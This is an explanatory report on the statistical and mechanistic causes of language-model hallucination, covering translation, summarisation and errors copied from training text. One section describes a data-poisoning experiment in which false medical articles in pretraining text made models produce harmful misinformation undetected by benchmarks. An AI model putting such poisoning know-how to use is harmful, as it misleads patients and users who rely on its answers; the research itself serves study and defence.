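# Why Language Models Hallucinate: Statistical and Mechanistic Causes

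## What hallucination is and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. Their text is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false, and researchers call the false statements hallucinations.

On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what PGGB stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT, running GPT-5, gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which has no word beginning with B, and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

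Kalai and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, mark all three answers as wrong. The letters do have an established meaning in genomics. *Building pangenome graphs* (Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PanGenome Graph Builder, software that combines many genomes into one graph of their differences. None of the assistants said it did not know or asked where the user had met the letters. The example shows the usual form of the error, a specific answer in good English with no sign of doubt, though one question cannot show how often this happens.

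### Two senses of the word

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", which includes the PGGB answers. The term was narrower when it entered the field through machine translation and summarisation, where a program works from a source text and its output may stray from that text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) therefore treats hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness, meaning consistency with the source, and uses "factuality" for agreement with the world. General-purpose assistants often answer without a source text, and *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) counts both failures as hallucination, calling them "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination".

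The same statement can be a hallucination in one sense but not the other. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address, which is true of the world but contradicts the passage.

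As a remedy, they propose that anyone measuring hallucination first specify which facts count as the truth, how much of that truth the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. When a model summarizes an article, the article is the truth. If the article reports that a company's revenue of $2.1 billion missed expectations of $2.3 billion, a summary saying the company "exceeded" expectations is a hallucination. For an open question, the public record is the truth, so an answer saying that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is a hallucination, because Jon Fosse won it.

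Definitions of hallucination vary. Liu and colleagues label claims that nobody can check "unknown" and do not count them as hallucinations, whereas research on summarisation has long counted any addition that the source does not support, even if it is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows earlier work that separates hallucination from factuality. In this view, factuality is judged against an outside authority, while hallucination is a mismatch with the evidence that the model was supposed to use. If the training text counts as that evidence, an error that a model copies faithfully from it is false but is not a hallucination.

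In the broad sense, which covers all of these cases, a hallucination is a fluent statement presented as fact that is false or that the supplied source does not support. But this definition groups errors by how they look to a reader, and errors that look alike may have different causes.

### Predicting the next token

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are roughly whole words, but words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

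Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could follow. In the textbook's example, the text is "so long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The system picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. If "all" was added, "the" now has a probability of 0.77. This process repeats until the answer is complete. Each added token becomes part of the text the model continues, even if it was a poor choice.

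A language model answers questions by the same process. In its training text, answers tend to follow questions, so after "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the token "Charles" is probable, and after "Charles" the token "Darwin" is probable. The process is the same for a question about PGGB. "I don't know" is one more possible continuation, and the model produces it only if its tokens are probable enough.

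Training is what sets these probabilities. The model receives a stretch of real text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the next token. The training program then compares them with the token that actually followed and computes a penalty, the loss:

loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the token that followed)

A probability of 1 costs nothing, and the cost grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Suppose the text is "Whales are mammals", each word is one token, and the model gives these (invented) probabilities:

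| Token that followed | Probability the model gave it | Loss (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Whales | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| are | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| mammals | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The average loss is 1.54. The training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to lower this average, and repeats this across the whole body of text. At every position, the model gets the real preceding words instead of the words it would have written itself. This practice, which Jurafsky and Martin describe, is usually called teacher forcing.

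Suppose that one sentence in ten of this kind reads "Whales are fish". A model that gives "mammals" 0.9 and "fish" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 on the third word. A model that gives "mammals" 0.99 and "fish" 0.01 has an average loss of 0.47. The second model would be right about whales more often, but its loss is higher because it matches the text less well. The formula does not account for whether a sentence is true. OpenAI points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to imitate.

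Learning to predict text can teach a model facts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is", where predicting the next words well requires having learned that Virginia Woolf wrote the book. But a statement that recurs in the training text gets a high probability whether it is true or false. Kalai and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, facts that appear only once lead to errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods.

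### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Llama 3.1 405B, an example Jurafsky and Martin mention, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text well but has not been trained specifically to answer people.

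Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into two steps. In instruction tuning, the model trains on questions and commands paired with suitable responses, using the same loss as in pretraining. In preference alignment, each training example is a prompt with two possible replies, and a judge, usually a person, has accepted one and rejected the other. Reinforcement learning or a related method then makes the accepted kind of reply more probable.

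This second step can favour true answers, since a judge who recognises a false answer can reject it. But the quality of the signal depends on what the judge knows. A person who has never heard of PGGB may well prefer a confident expansion of the abbreviation to an admission of ignorance.

### Calibration and abstention

Calibration measures how closely probabilities match actual frequencies across many predictions. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, and her other forecasts match in the same way. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated, even though her forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

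A language model is calibrated to the extent that the probabilities it assigns to statements match how often those statements are true. Measuring this for open questions takes some work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question to a model many times, grouped the answers by meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They tested models of 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four datasets. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. When their confidence was about 70%, for example, the most common answer was right about 70% of the time. Post-trained models were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that wrote out their reasoning first. *Calibrated Language Models and How to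 Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that instruction tuning left open models overconfident on a multiple-choice exam.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute base models' calibration to the training loss, even though the models aren't explicitly trained to be calibrated. If a model is 70% confident on questions it answers correctly only 60% of the time, it could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its top answers, and long training should find such a simple improvement. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvements of this type remain. They assume that training finds these improvements, which is plausible and consistent with their measurements.

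Calibration does not prevent hallucination. A calibrated model that always gives its most probable answer will be wrong on about three in ten of the questions where its confidence is 70%, and the wrong answers can read just like the right ones. The model could avoid these false statements by abstaining, which means giving a reply such as "I don't know" in place of an answer. Kalai and colleagues also count a request for more context as abstention. By abstaining, the three assistants could have avoided error on PGGB without knowing any genomics. They did not produce the right expansion, and they gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. An explanation of the first failure may not explain the second, particularly as most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining.

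### How to show a cause

Several explanations fit the PGGB answers about equally well. The PanGenome Graph Builder may appear too rarely in the training text for the models to have learned it. The models may have learned the name but failed to retrieve it, or post-training may have taught them to give an expansion whether or not they had learned the correct one. Reading the answers more closely will not show which explanation is right. Hallucination research has four better ways to distinguish them, and each case that follows is assessed by which of the four it offers.

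A mathematical proof shows that error must follow from stated assumptions. Kalai and colleagues, for example, assume that the training text is free of errors and that every plausible text is either valid or erroneous. If the assumptions hold, so does the conclusion, so the remaining dispute is over how closely real models and text match the assumptions.

Researchers can also count how often a fact appears in the training data and compare that count with how often the model gets the fact right. This works on full-sized models if the researchers have access to the data. But the correlation alone doesn't show how much frequency matters, because famous facts also differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as appearing in more varied wording.

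A controlled training run can test whether a training choice causes a change in a model's behavior. Researchers train two models that differ in only one respect and compare the results. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* uses this method to study calibration. It fine-tunes several models on a common dataset, with and without label smoothing, a change to the loss that moves a little of the target probability away from the correct token. Calibration error fell with smoothing while accuracy hardly changed, which is good evidence that the change in the loss caused the improvement. Because training is expensive, such experiments mostly use small models or short late stages of training, and the results may not carry over to models many times larger.

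The last is an intervention inside a trained model. Researchers suppress or strengthen part of its internal activity while it produces an answer, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, that activity helped cause the answer, which observing the model from outside could not establish. The finding holds for the model and prompts they tested, and it doesn't explain why training produced that mechanism.

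## Translations and summaries that depart from their source

Researchers first studied hallucination closely in machine translation, where it is easier to recognise than in an answer about PGGB. A translation program receives a sentence in one language, the source, and writes a sentence in another, the target. The source contains everything the target should express, so a bilingual reader can check the target without looking anything up.

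A neural translation model has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which is in effect a language model that takes those numbers as an extra input. Developers train both on a parallel corpus, a large collection of sentences paired with their translations, using the same loss as for a language model. When translating from German, the decoder can write good English while making almost no use of the German sentence, and a user who can't read German has no warning that this has happened. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* observes that this danger comes with the fluency of neural systems, which is greater than that of earlier statistical systems.

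### One inserted token

Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, showed that a simple search can find translations "completely untethered from the source material". They changed a source sentence slightly and looked for a drastic change in the output. *Hallucination*, study notes on the paper, gives the design and the figures.

The researchers started with German sentences from a standard 2016 test set and kept those that their model translated acceptably into English. They inserted one token into each sentence, at the beginning, at the end, second from the end or at a random point in the middle. The token was a punctuation mark, one of the 100 most common tokens, one of the 100 least common, or one of 100 sampled at random from the rest. They then compared the model's translations of the original and altered sentences.

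To compare the translations, they adapted BLEU, a standard measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. Their version counted only single words and pairs of words, so even a little shared vocabulary raised the score. They included an original translation only if it scored above 0.09, and they counted the new translation as a hallucination if it scored 0.01 or less. At that level, the two English sentences share almost no words, although the German sentences differ by a single token.

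According to the notes, the search succeeded on 73% of sentences when the system always took the most probable next token, and on 48% with beam search, which keeps several partial translations and chooses the best one at the end. The main model was a recurrent network, an older design. A very small version of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, hallucinated about 15% of the time.

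These percentages show the share of sentences for which a determined search can trigger a hallucination. Hallucinations are much less common in ordinary translation, and *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) calls them a "well known but atypical issue" in the field. Still, the experiment established that the inserted token caused the change, since nothing else was different.

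A word outside the model's vocabulary can have a similar effect. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022), inserting a placeholder for an unknown word into 200 sentences with high translation-quality scores sharply reduced the quality of a Romanian–English model's output. The drop was larger when the placeholder came early in the sentence.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried several remedies. The most successful was adding an altered copy of every training sentence, which doubled the training set. This appears to have made the model more resistant to the kinds of tokens and positions it had met in training, which is a narrower gain than learning to stay close to the source in general.

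### Memorised sentence pairs

The 2018 experiment did not show why only some sentences led to hallucinations. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) proposed that these sentences are the ones the model has memorised.

They needed a way to measure memorisation, so they trained ten models on different random subsets of a German–English corpus. Each subset had about 101,000 of the corpus's 160,000 sentence pairs, which means that any given pair was usually in some subsets and missing from others. The memorisation value of a pair is then:

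memorisation = average score on the pair when it was in training − average score on the pair when it was not

A value near 0 means the models translated the sentence equally well or equally badly whether or not they had seen it. A high value means they needed to see that example to translate it well. The sentence "they have the same brain, and the same eeg" had a value of 0, while "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", with the translation "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", had a value of 0.94.

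Raunak and colleagues took the 100 sentence pairs with the highest memorisation values and 100 random pairs from the rest. They added each of 30 common tokens to the front of every source sentence and applied the 2018 test for hallucination. In the memorised group, 51 sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with 1 in the random group. When they measured memorisation with BLEU instead of a character-matching score, the counts were 42 and 2.

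The size of the effect depends on the measure. The gap narrowed to 8 against 4 when they counted only exact matches with the reference translation. They attribute this to the coarser measure, which is reasonable, since exact matching counts a translation that differs by one word as a complete failure.

The two groups also differed in attention, the weights that determine how much each source token contributes to each word of the translation. For memorised sentences, attention was concentrated on fewer source tokens, a pattern that earlier studies had found in hallucinated translations. The model may have stored a whole translation as the response to one exact input. If so, that translation would no longer fit when the input changed, and the model would have little general skill for translating similar sentences.

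The evidence that memorisation predicts fragility is strong, and the evidence that it causes fragility is weaker. Training with and without a sentence pair is a proper way to measure memorisation, but comparing memorised sentences with others shows only a correlation. The memorised sentences look odd. Besides "mjam", they include lines of arithmetic and repeated shouts of "move", and such sentences might be fragile even if the model had not memorised them. A test that varied memorisation while keeping the sentences the same would show whether memorisation is the cause.

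### Mismatched pairs in the training corpus

Translation models also hallucinate on unaltered input. Raunak and colleagues call these natural hallucinations and divide them into two types. A detached hallucination is a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. One of their models translated a German sentence about the need for rigorous controls as text beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination is an inadequate translation that repeats a phrase. A sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas became a rambling statement about "the us" that used "has been in the" three times.

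One explanation for translations that depart from their source is that parallel corpora contain mismatched pairs. Developers collect much of this text from the web with programs that match sentences likely to be translations of each other, and some of the matches are wrong. Even a standard corpus used in one experiment paired a German sentence meaning "and we had no idea where he was" with "it looks like the technological problem is solved". This fault differs from the factual errors that a model can copy from web text, because both sentences in a mismatched pair can be true.

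To test the explanation, the researchers trained one model on the original corpus and four more on the same corpus plus about 21,000 wrong pairs, roughly 12% of the total. The wrong pairs followed a different pattern for each of the four. All five models then translated the same 21 test sentences, and the researchers checked the output by hand. The table converts their reported percentages to counts.

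| Wrong pairs added to training | German to English, of 21 | English to German, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, each with a different unrelated target | 7 hallucinations | 3 hallucinations |
| Different sources sharing 21 unrelated targets | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training target | 2 hallucinations, both exact copies |
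| 21 sources, each with 1,000 different unrelated targets | 16 oscillatory hallucinations | 10 oscillatory hallucinations |
| 21 sources, each with one unrelated target, repeated 1,000 times | All 21 wrong targets reproduced | All 21 wrong targets reproduced |

The training data for the models in the last two rows included the test sources, paired with wrong targets. The models in the second and third rows hallucinated on test sources that were absent from their training data. One test sentence means that an unpleasant situation should be avoided in future. The model whose wrong pairs shared 21 targets translated it as "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this".

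This controlled training run shows that wrong pairs can cause hallucinations and that the pattern of the wrong pairs affects the type of hallucination. The oscillatory result is especially clear because it appeared in both directions and almost nowhere else. However, the test is small, with only 21 sentences, and the counts in the second and third rows differ a good deal between directions.

The wrong pairs hardly affected BLEU, the usual measure of translation quality. On an ordinary test set, the German–English model without added noise scored 33.65, and the four noisy models scored between 33.26 and 34.03, so a developer who checked only BLEU would have missed the problem. This may be partly because the wrong pairs came from a different corpus than the clean ones. The models could learn to translate badly only when the text resembled the wrong pairs, and the ordinary test set contained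 no such text. Good and bad pairs are probably harder to tell apart in text from the web.

Raunak and colleagues then studied the effect of using a faulty model for knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another's translations. They counted translations as suspected hallucinations if they were among the least similar to their source and also repeated a phrase or appeared for several different sources. The original corpus contained 41 of these. The count rose to 120 when a model trained without added noise retranslated the corpus, and to 688 when the model whose wrong pairs shared 21 targets retranslated it. These counts are rough because the method misses most oscillatory output.

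In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation*, one model learned to copy another's translations. It hallucinated less in most language pairs when given several translations of each sentence instead of one. English to Bambara was an exception, and the copied model was particularly poor at that pair.

Hallucination in translation has causes besides bad training pairs. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, attribute part of it to exposure bias, which arises because the model trains on correct preceding text but generates from its own output.

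### Summaries that say more than the article

A wrong translation pair is an accident, but a summarisation pair can be faulty even when a competent person wrote the summary. XSum, a dataset for training and testing summarisers, has 226,711 BBC articles. It uses the single sentence with which the journalist introduced each article as the reference summary, and the rest of the article as the source. Journalists often put information in the introduction that appears nowhere else in the article, so the summary contains information that its source lacks, a mismatch called source-reference divergence.

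Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often summaries depart from their source. They sampled 500 articles and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by different models trained on XSum. Three trained annotators compared each of the 2,500 summaries with its article and marked any text that the article did not support. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article.

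The annotators also sorted the unsupported text into two types. An intrinsic hallucination misuses information from the article. For example, one article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won his party's nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Sadiq Khan, but a model described Khan as a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something the article does not contain, as when another model called Goldsmith "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith". The table shows the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked at least one word.

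| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network that can copy words from the article | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer starting from BERT, a pretrained model | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |
| BBC journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |

The models added unsupported material about as often as the journalists did, but more than 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Maynez and colleagues found this by having annotators check the models' unfaithful summaries against Wikipedia and Google Search. They presumed that the journalists' summaries were factual and did not check them. The models had learned that a summary often contains details such as the year of an election, but they frequently supplied the wrong one, whereas the journalist who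 added "2016" to the mayoral election knew the year.

The models in the table misused information from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did, so they can't have learned all of those errors by imitating divergent summaries. Pretraining also improved faithfulness. The two Transformers had the same number and size of layers and trained on the same pairs, but the one that started from BERT wrote faithful summaries 26.9% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the other. Another 7.8% of the BERT-based model's summaries added true information that wasn't in the article, which it may have learned during pretraining.

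The study does not prove that the reference summaries caused the models' additions, because all four models learned from the same dataset. A comparison between datasets helps a little. In *FEQA* (2020), which introduced a test of faithfulness, people checked summaries from models trained on XSum and on CNN/DailyMail, a dataset whose reference summaries are the highlights published with news stories. After training on XSum, two of the models made faithfulness errors in more than half of their sentences. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail were significantly more faithful, but they also copied most of their wording from the article, which left fewer chances to add anything. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the reference summaries from the effect of copying.

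### Why the loss rewards unsupported detail

The stronger argument for a causal link comes from the loss itself. Suppose that a training set has 100 articles about London mayoral elections and that none of them gives the year. Each reference summary begins "Labour has chosen its candidate for the", and the journalists continue in three ways (the numbers are invented):

| Next token in the reference | Number of summaries | Probability that gives the lowest loss |
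|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 2012 | 25 | 0.25 |
| mayoral | 25 | 0.25 |

Every journalist who wrote a year wrote the right one, but the model has no access to what the journalist knew. If nothing in the articles distinguishes the two elections, the lowest average loss the model can reach at this position is 1.04, which it gets by matching the frequencies.

A more careful model would leave out a year that isn't in the article. If it gives "mayoral" a probability of 0.90 and each year 0.05, its average loss is 2.27. Training therefore moves the model away from this behaviour and towards the frequencies in the references. When the trained model summarises a new article about the 2012 election that doesn't state the year, "2016" is its most probable continuation, and a summary with that year will be false even though every training summary was true.

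The same point holds for whole summaries. Write x for the article, k for what the journalist knew besides, and y for the summary. The journalist's choice depends on both x and k, but the model receives only x. The distribution q that minimises the loss is

q(y | x) = Σₖ p(k | x) · p(y | x, k)

The model learns an average of the summaries that journalists would have written, weighted by how likely each piece of background knowledge is given the article. This average is a fair statement of uncertainty. The problem arises when the system picks one summary from it and writes it as confidently as a journalist who had the background knowledge behind that summary.

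This explains why the models in the XSum study added material nearly as often as people did but were so often wrong. When the references stay within the article, the same loss trains a model to stay within it too. Maynez and colleagues also argue that training for likelihood "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful", and that a decoder that attends little to its source behaves like an open-ended language model.

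The formula may also explain the oscillatory translations. If a training corpus pairs one source with 1,000 unrelated targets, the best prediction is an average over all of them, so no single sentence is probable. A system that searches for probable text is then likely to string together common phrases. Raunak and colleagues suggest that this kind of noise makes the decoder unstable, which is compatible with this explanation, but they did not test the mechanism inside the model.

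### Removing the bad pairs

If bad training pairs cause hallucinations, removing them should make hallucinations less frequent. The translation experiment supports this, since the model trained without added noise produced none on the 21 test sentences, the result a perfect filter would have given. Raunak and colleagues recommend filtering corpora for invalid pairs, but they did not measure how well an actual filter works. A real filter will miss some bad pairs and discard some good ones.

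A different approach, loss truncation, uses the training loss to find the bad pairs. Kang and Hashimoto proposed it in 2020 and tested it on summarisation. An unsupported name is usually hard to predict, so its loss is high (6.9 at a probability of 0.001), and pairs with a lot of unsupported detail should stand out. According to Raunak and colleagues, the method estimates the quality of each training example from the partly trained model's loss, and so limits the effect of noisy references.

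But loss is an imperfect guide to quality. Models could hardly produce the correct translation "Gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" without having seen it, so a method that discards high-loss pairs might discard this one. A wrong pair that a model has memorised after many repetitions has a very low loss. The method can also miss predictable additions. In the mayoral example, "2016" has a loss of only 0.69, even though the article doesn't support it.

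Maynez and colleagues filtered the models' output instead of changing the training data. For each article, they chose whichever of the four models' summaries was rated best supported by an entailment classifier, a program that estimates whether one text follows from another. The share of faithful summaries rose modestly, from 26.9% for the best single model to 31.5%, and to 31.7% after the classifier was trained further on the annotators' judgements. Selection can help only when at least one of the candidates is faithful, and more than two thirds of the chosen summaries still contained something that the article did not support.

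### How far this applies to current models

All the systems in these experiments were small by present standards, and most learned their task almost entirely from pairs of sources and targets. A current language model learns to translate and summarise mainly through pretraining on ordinary text, and sees paired examples later, during instruction tuning. A flaw in one paired dataset should therefore affect it less than XSum affected the summarisers of 2020. The advantage of the summariser that started from BERT also suggests this. But the argument about the loss applies to models of any size. If developers fine-tune a large model on responses that contain details missing from the prompt, the model still minimises its loss by supplying such details.

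Language models also still depart from a supplied text in a related task, answering questions from it. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five open models on this task. They trained classifiers to mark hallucinated tokens in 30 European languages and measured the share of answers with at least one marked token. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, had its highest rate in Icelandic, at 60%. Larger models generally had lower rates, and the two largest, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, had the lowest rates in most languages.

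These figures aren't directly comparable to the 73% to 79% from the XSum study. It is easier to stay faithful to a text when answering a question about it than when compressing a whole article into a sentence. The classifiers also learned from artificial hallucinations, so they may miss or misjudge some real ones. Comparisons within the study are more informative. Although every question came with its source, the models hallucinated more in languages with less text available for training, most of all in Icelandic.

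## “Vegetative electron microscopy” and other errors copied from training text

Apart from mismatched pairs, training text contains false statements, and a model may repeat them. A well-documented example is "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique that sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface to form an image.

### From a scanned page to a language model

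A Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper on wastewater and commented on it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for criticism of published research. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers faulty and withdrawn papers, reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, then found the phrase in several more articles, most with authors from Iran. He suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that turns scanned pages into text would join the words if it read straight across the gap.

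Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also describe a second, unrelated origin in Farsi, where the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. In a follow-up to its first report, Retraction Watch also raised the possibility that a Farsi typo, rather than careless use of AI, explains the phrase's appearance in published papers.

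The typo better explains the first papers. It accounts for their Iranian authors, and the two early papers came out before OpenAI released GPT-3, the first model known to produce the phrase, in 2020. It also fits a later correction by the publisher MDPI, which changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy" in one article. But the digitization error may still have put the phrase into digital text that a model could learn from.

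By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy". Springer Nature had retracted one, citing compromised peer review among other problems. Elsevier first defended the phrase in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. According to Snoswell and colleagues, Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

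Snoswell and colleagues tested which models had learned the phrase by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently wrote "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. For one version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most probable completions were all the nonsense phrase, and they were 2.2 times as probable as the next alternative. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024.

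They then compared public information about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages. This is plausible, since *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes Common Crawl as one of the most important sources of pretraining data. But the models differ in other ways. GPT-3 has more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it could have memorised a rare phrase that GPT-2 was trained on but did not retain. BERT is a poor comparison because it fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. And a prompt taken from a paper makes the model more likely to recall that paper, so the test doesn't show how often the phrase would appear in an ordinary answer about microscopes.

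The case is good evidence that the models copied the phrase, because they are unlikely to have produced the same odd wording independently. It can't show how much false training text is needed to make a model's answers worse, because measuring that requires a controlled training run.

### False text: an experiment with medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on The Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets that includes web pages, books and medical papers, after replacing a small share of the text with false medical articles.

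According to the paper's supplement, Alber and colleagues trained seven 1.3-billion-parameter models, one on the ordinary text and six on text in which false articles made up 0.5% or 1.0% of the tokens. Each model trained on 31.4 billion tokens, about a million per step, so at the higher dose about 10,000 tokens in each step came from false articles. The researchers then gave the models plain openings, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand for medical harm.

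The models trained on false articles were far more likely to produce misinformation about the topics in those articles. They also produced more harmful text than the clean model on medical topics that the false articles did not target, according to Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of a news report that quotes the paper. The models may have picked up a general habit from the false articles, such as recommending treatments that don't work.

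Half a percent of a training corpus is still a lot of text, so the researchers tried much smaller doses, using vaccine misinformation. The smallest was 0.001%. In their larger training runs, with 4-billion-parameter models, this was one million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 articles, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (2025), a review that gives the same figure, calls the prompts "adversarial", but the supplement lists ordinary phrases such as "side effects of" followed by a vaccine's name.

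A dose this small can have an effect because all of the false text concerns one subject. One million tokens are a negligible share of 100 billion, but they are a larger share of the training text about vaccines, which is the share that matters when the prompt is about vaccines.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal the damage. The researchers tested the models on general language tasks and on medical exams, including 1,273 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, and the corrupted models did as well as the clean ones. BLEU scores similarly failed to reveal the wrong translation pairs. A general medical exam has few questions on any one targeted topic, and its questions are multiple choice, whereas the harm appeared in free text. Models this small may also score so low on such exams that corruption can't lower their scores much.

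The corrupted and clean models differed in little besides their training text, so the experiment shows that the false text caused the harm. The amount of harm caused by ordinary errors on the web is less certain. The false articles were written to mislead and concentrated on chosen topics, while a common medical myth on the web appears alongside many pages that contradict it. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the smallest dose of false text had a modest effect.

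### Outdated text: the effective cutoff

Text that was true when written can also become false later. Developers usually publish a cutoff date for a model, when they stopped collecting its training data, and users tend to assume the model's knowledge is current to that date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) showed that the knowledge is often much older. The paper defines a model's effective cutoff for a resource, such as Wikipedia, as the date of the version that the model matches most closely.

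To find each model's effective cutoff, the researchers took about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured the model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a low value means that the model predicts the text well. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest perplexity.

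| Model | Wikipedia text in its training data | Version it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Copy from March 2020, included three times | March 2020 |
| RedPajama | Copy from March 2023, plus web pages | Mid-2019 |
| FalconRW | None from Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites | About January 2020 |

RedPajama's training data included a complete copy of Wikipedia from 2023, yet the model matched text almost four years older. When Cheng and colleagues searched the data, they found that over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in it were versions from before 2023. One reason is that a new Common Crawl collection contains many old pages, because other websites copy Wikipedia articles and do not update them. The other is that the programs developers use to remove duplicates miss copies that differ only in small details, such as spacing or citation numbers.

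A comparison between two versions of Pythia shows that the number of copies matters. One was trained on the standard Pile, which contains three copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia, and the other on a deduplicated version. The second model lacked the first's sharp match with March 2020 and had an earlier effective cutoff, because old copies from the web had more influence.

These models date from 2021 to 2024, and the exact dates don't apply to newer ones. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts an article, not how it answers a question, so a model that matches the 2019 text best might still give a newer fact when asked. But an example from Cheng and colleagues shows the risk. A person asks a model with a 2023 cutoff for tax advice and gets the 2022 tax code. The answer was once correct, and its wording may not show that it is out of date.

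### Conflicting text: a 70/30 example

When old and new versions are both in the training data, the model learns from statements that can't both be true. Suppose the data contains 100 copies of a museum's web page. Seventy of them are old and name the director as Keller, and 30 are recent and name her successor, Okafor. The pages are otherwise identical, and each name is one token. If the model gives "Keller" a probability of p and "Okafor" the rest, its average loss at that position is

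L(p) = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which means 0.7/p = 0.3/(1 − p), and so p = 0.7.

| Probability of "Keller" | Probability of "Okafor" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
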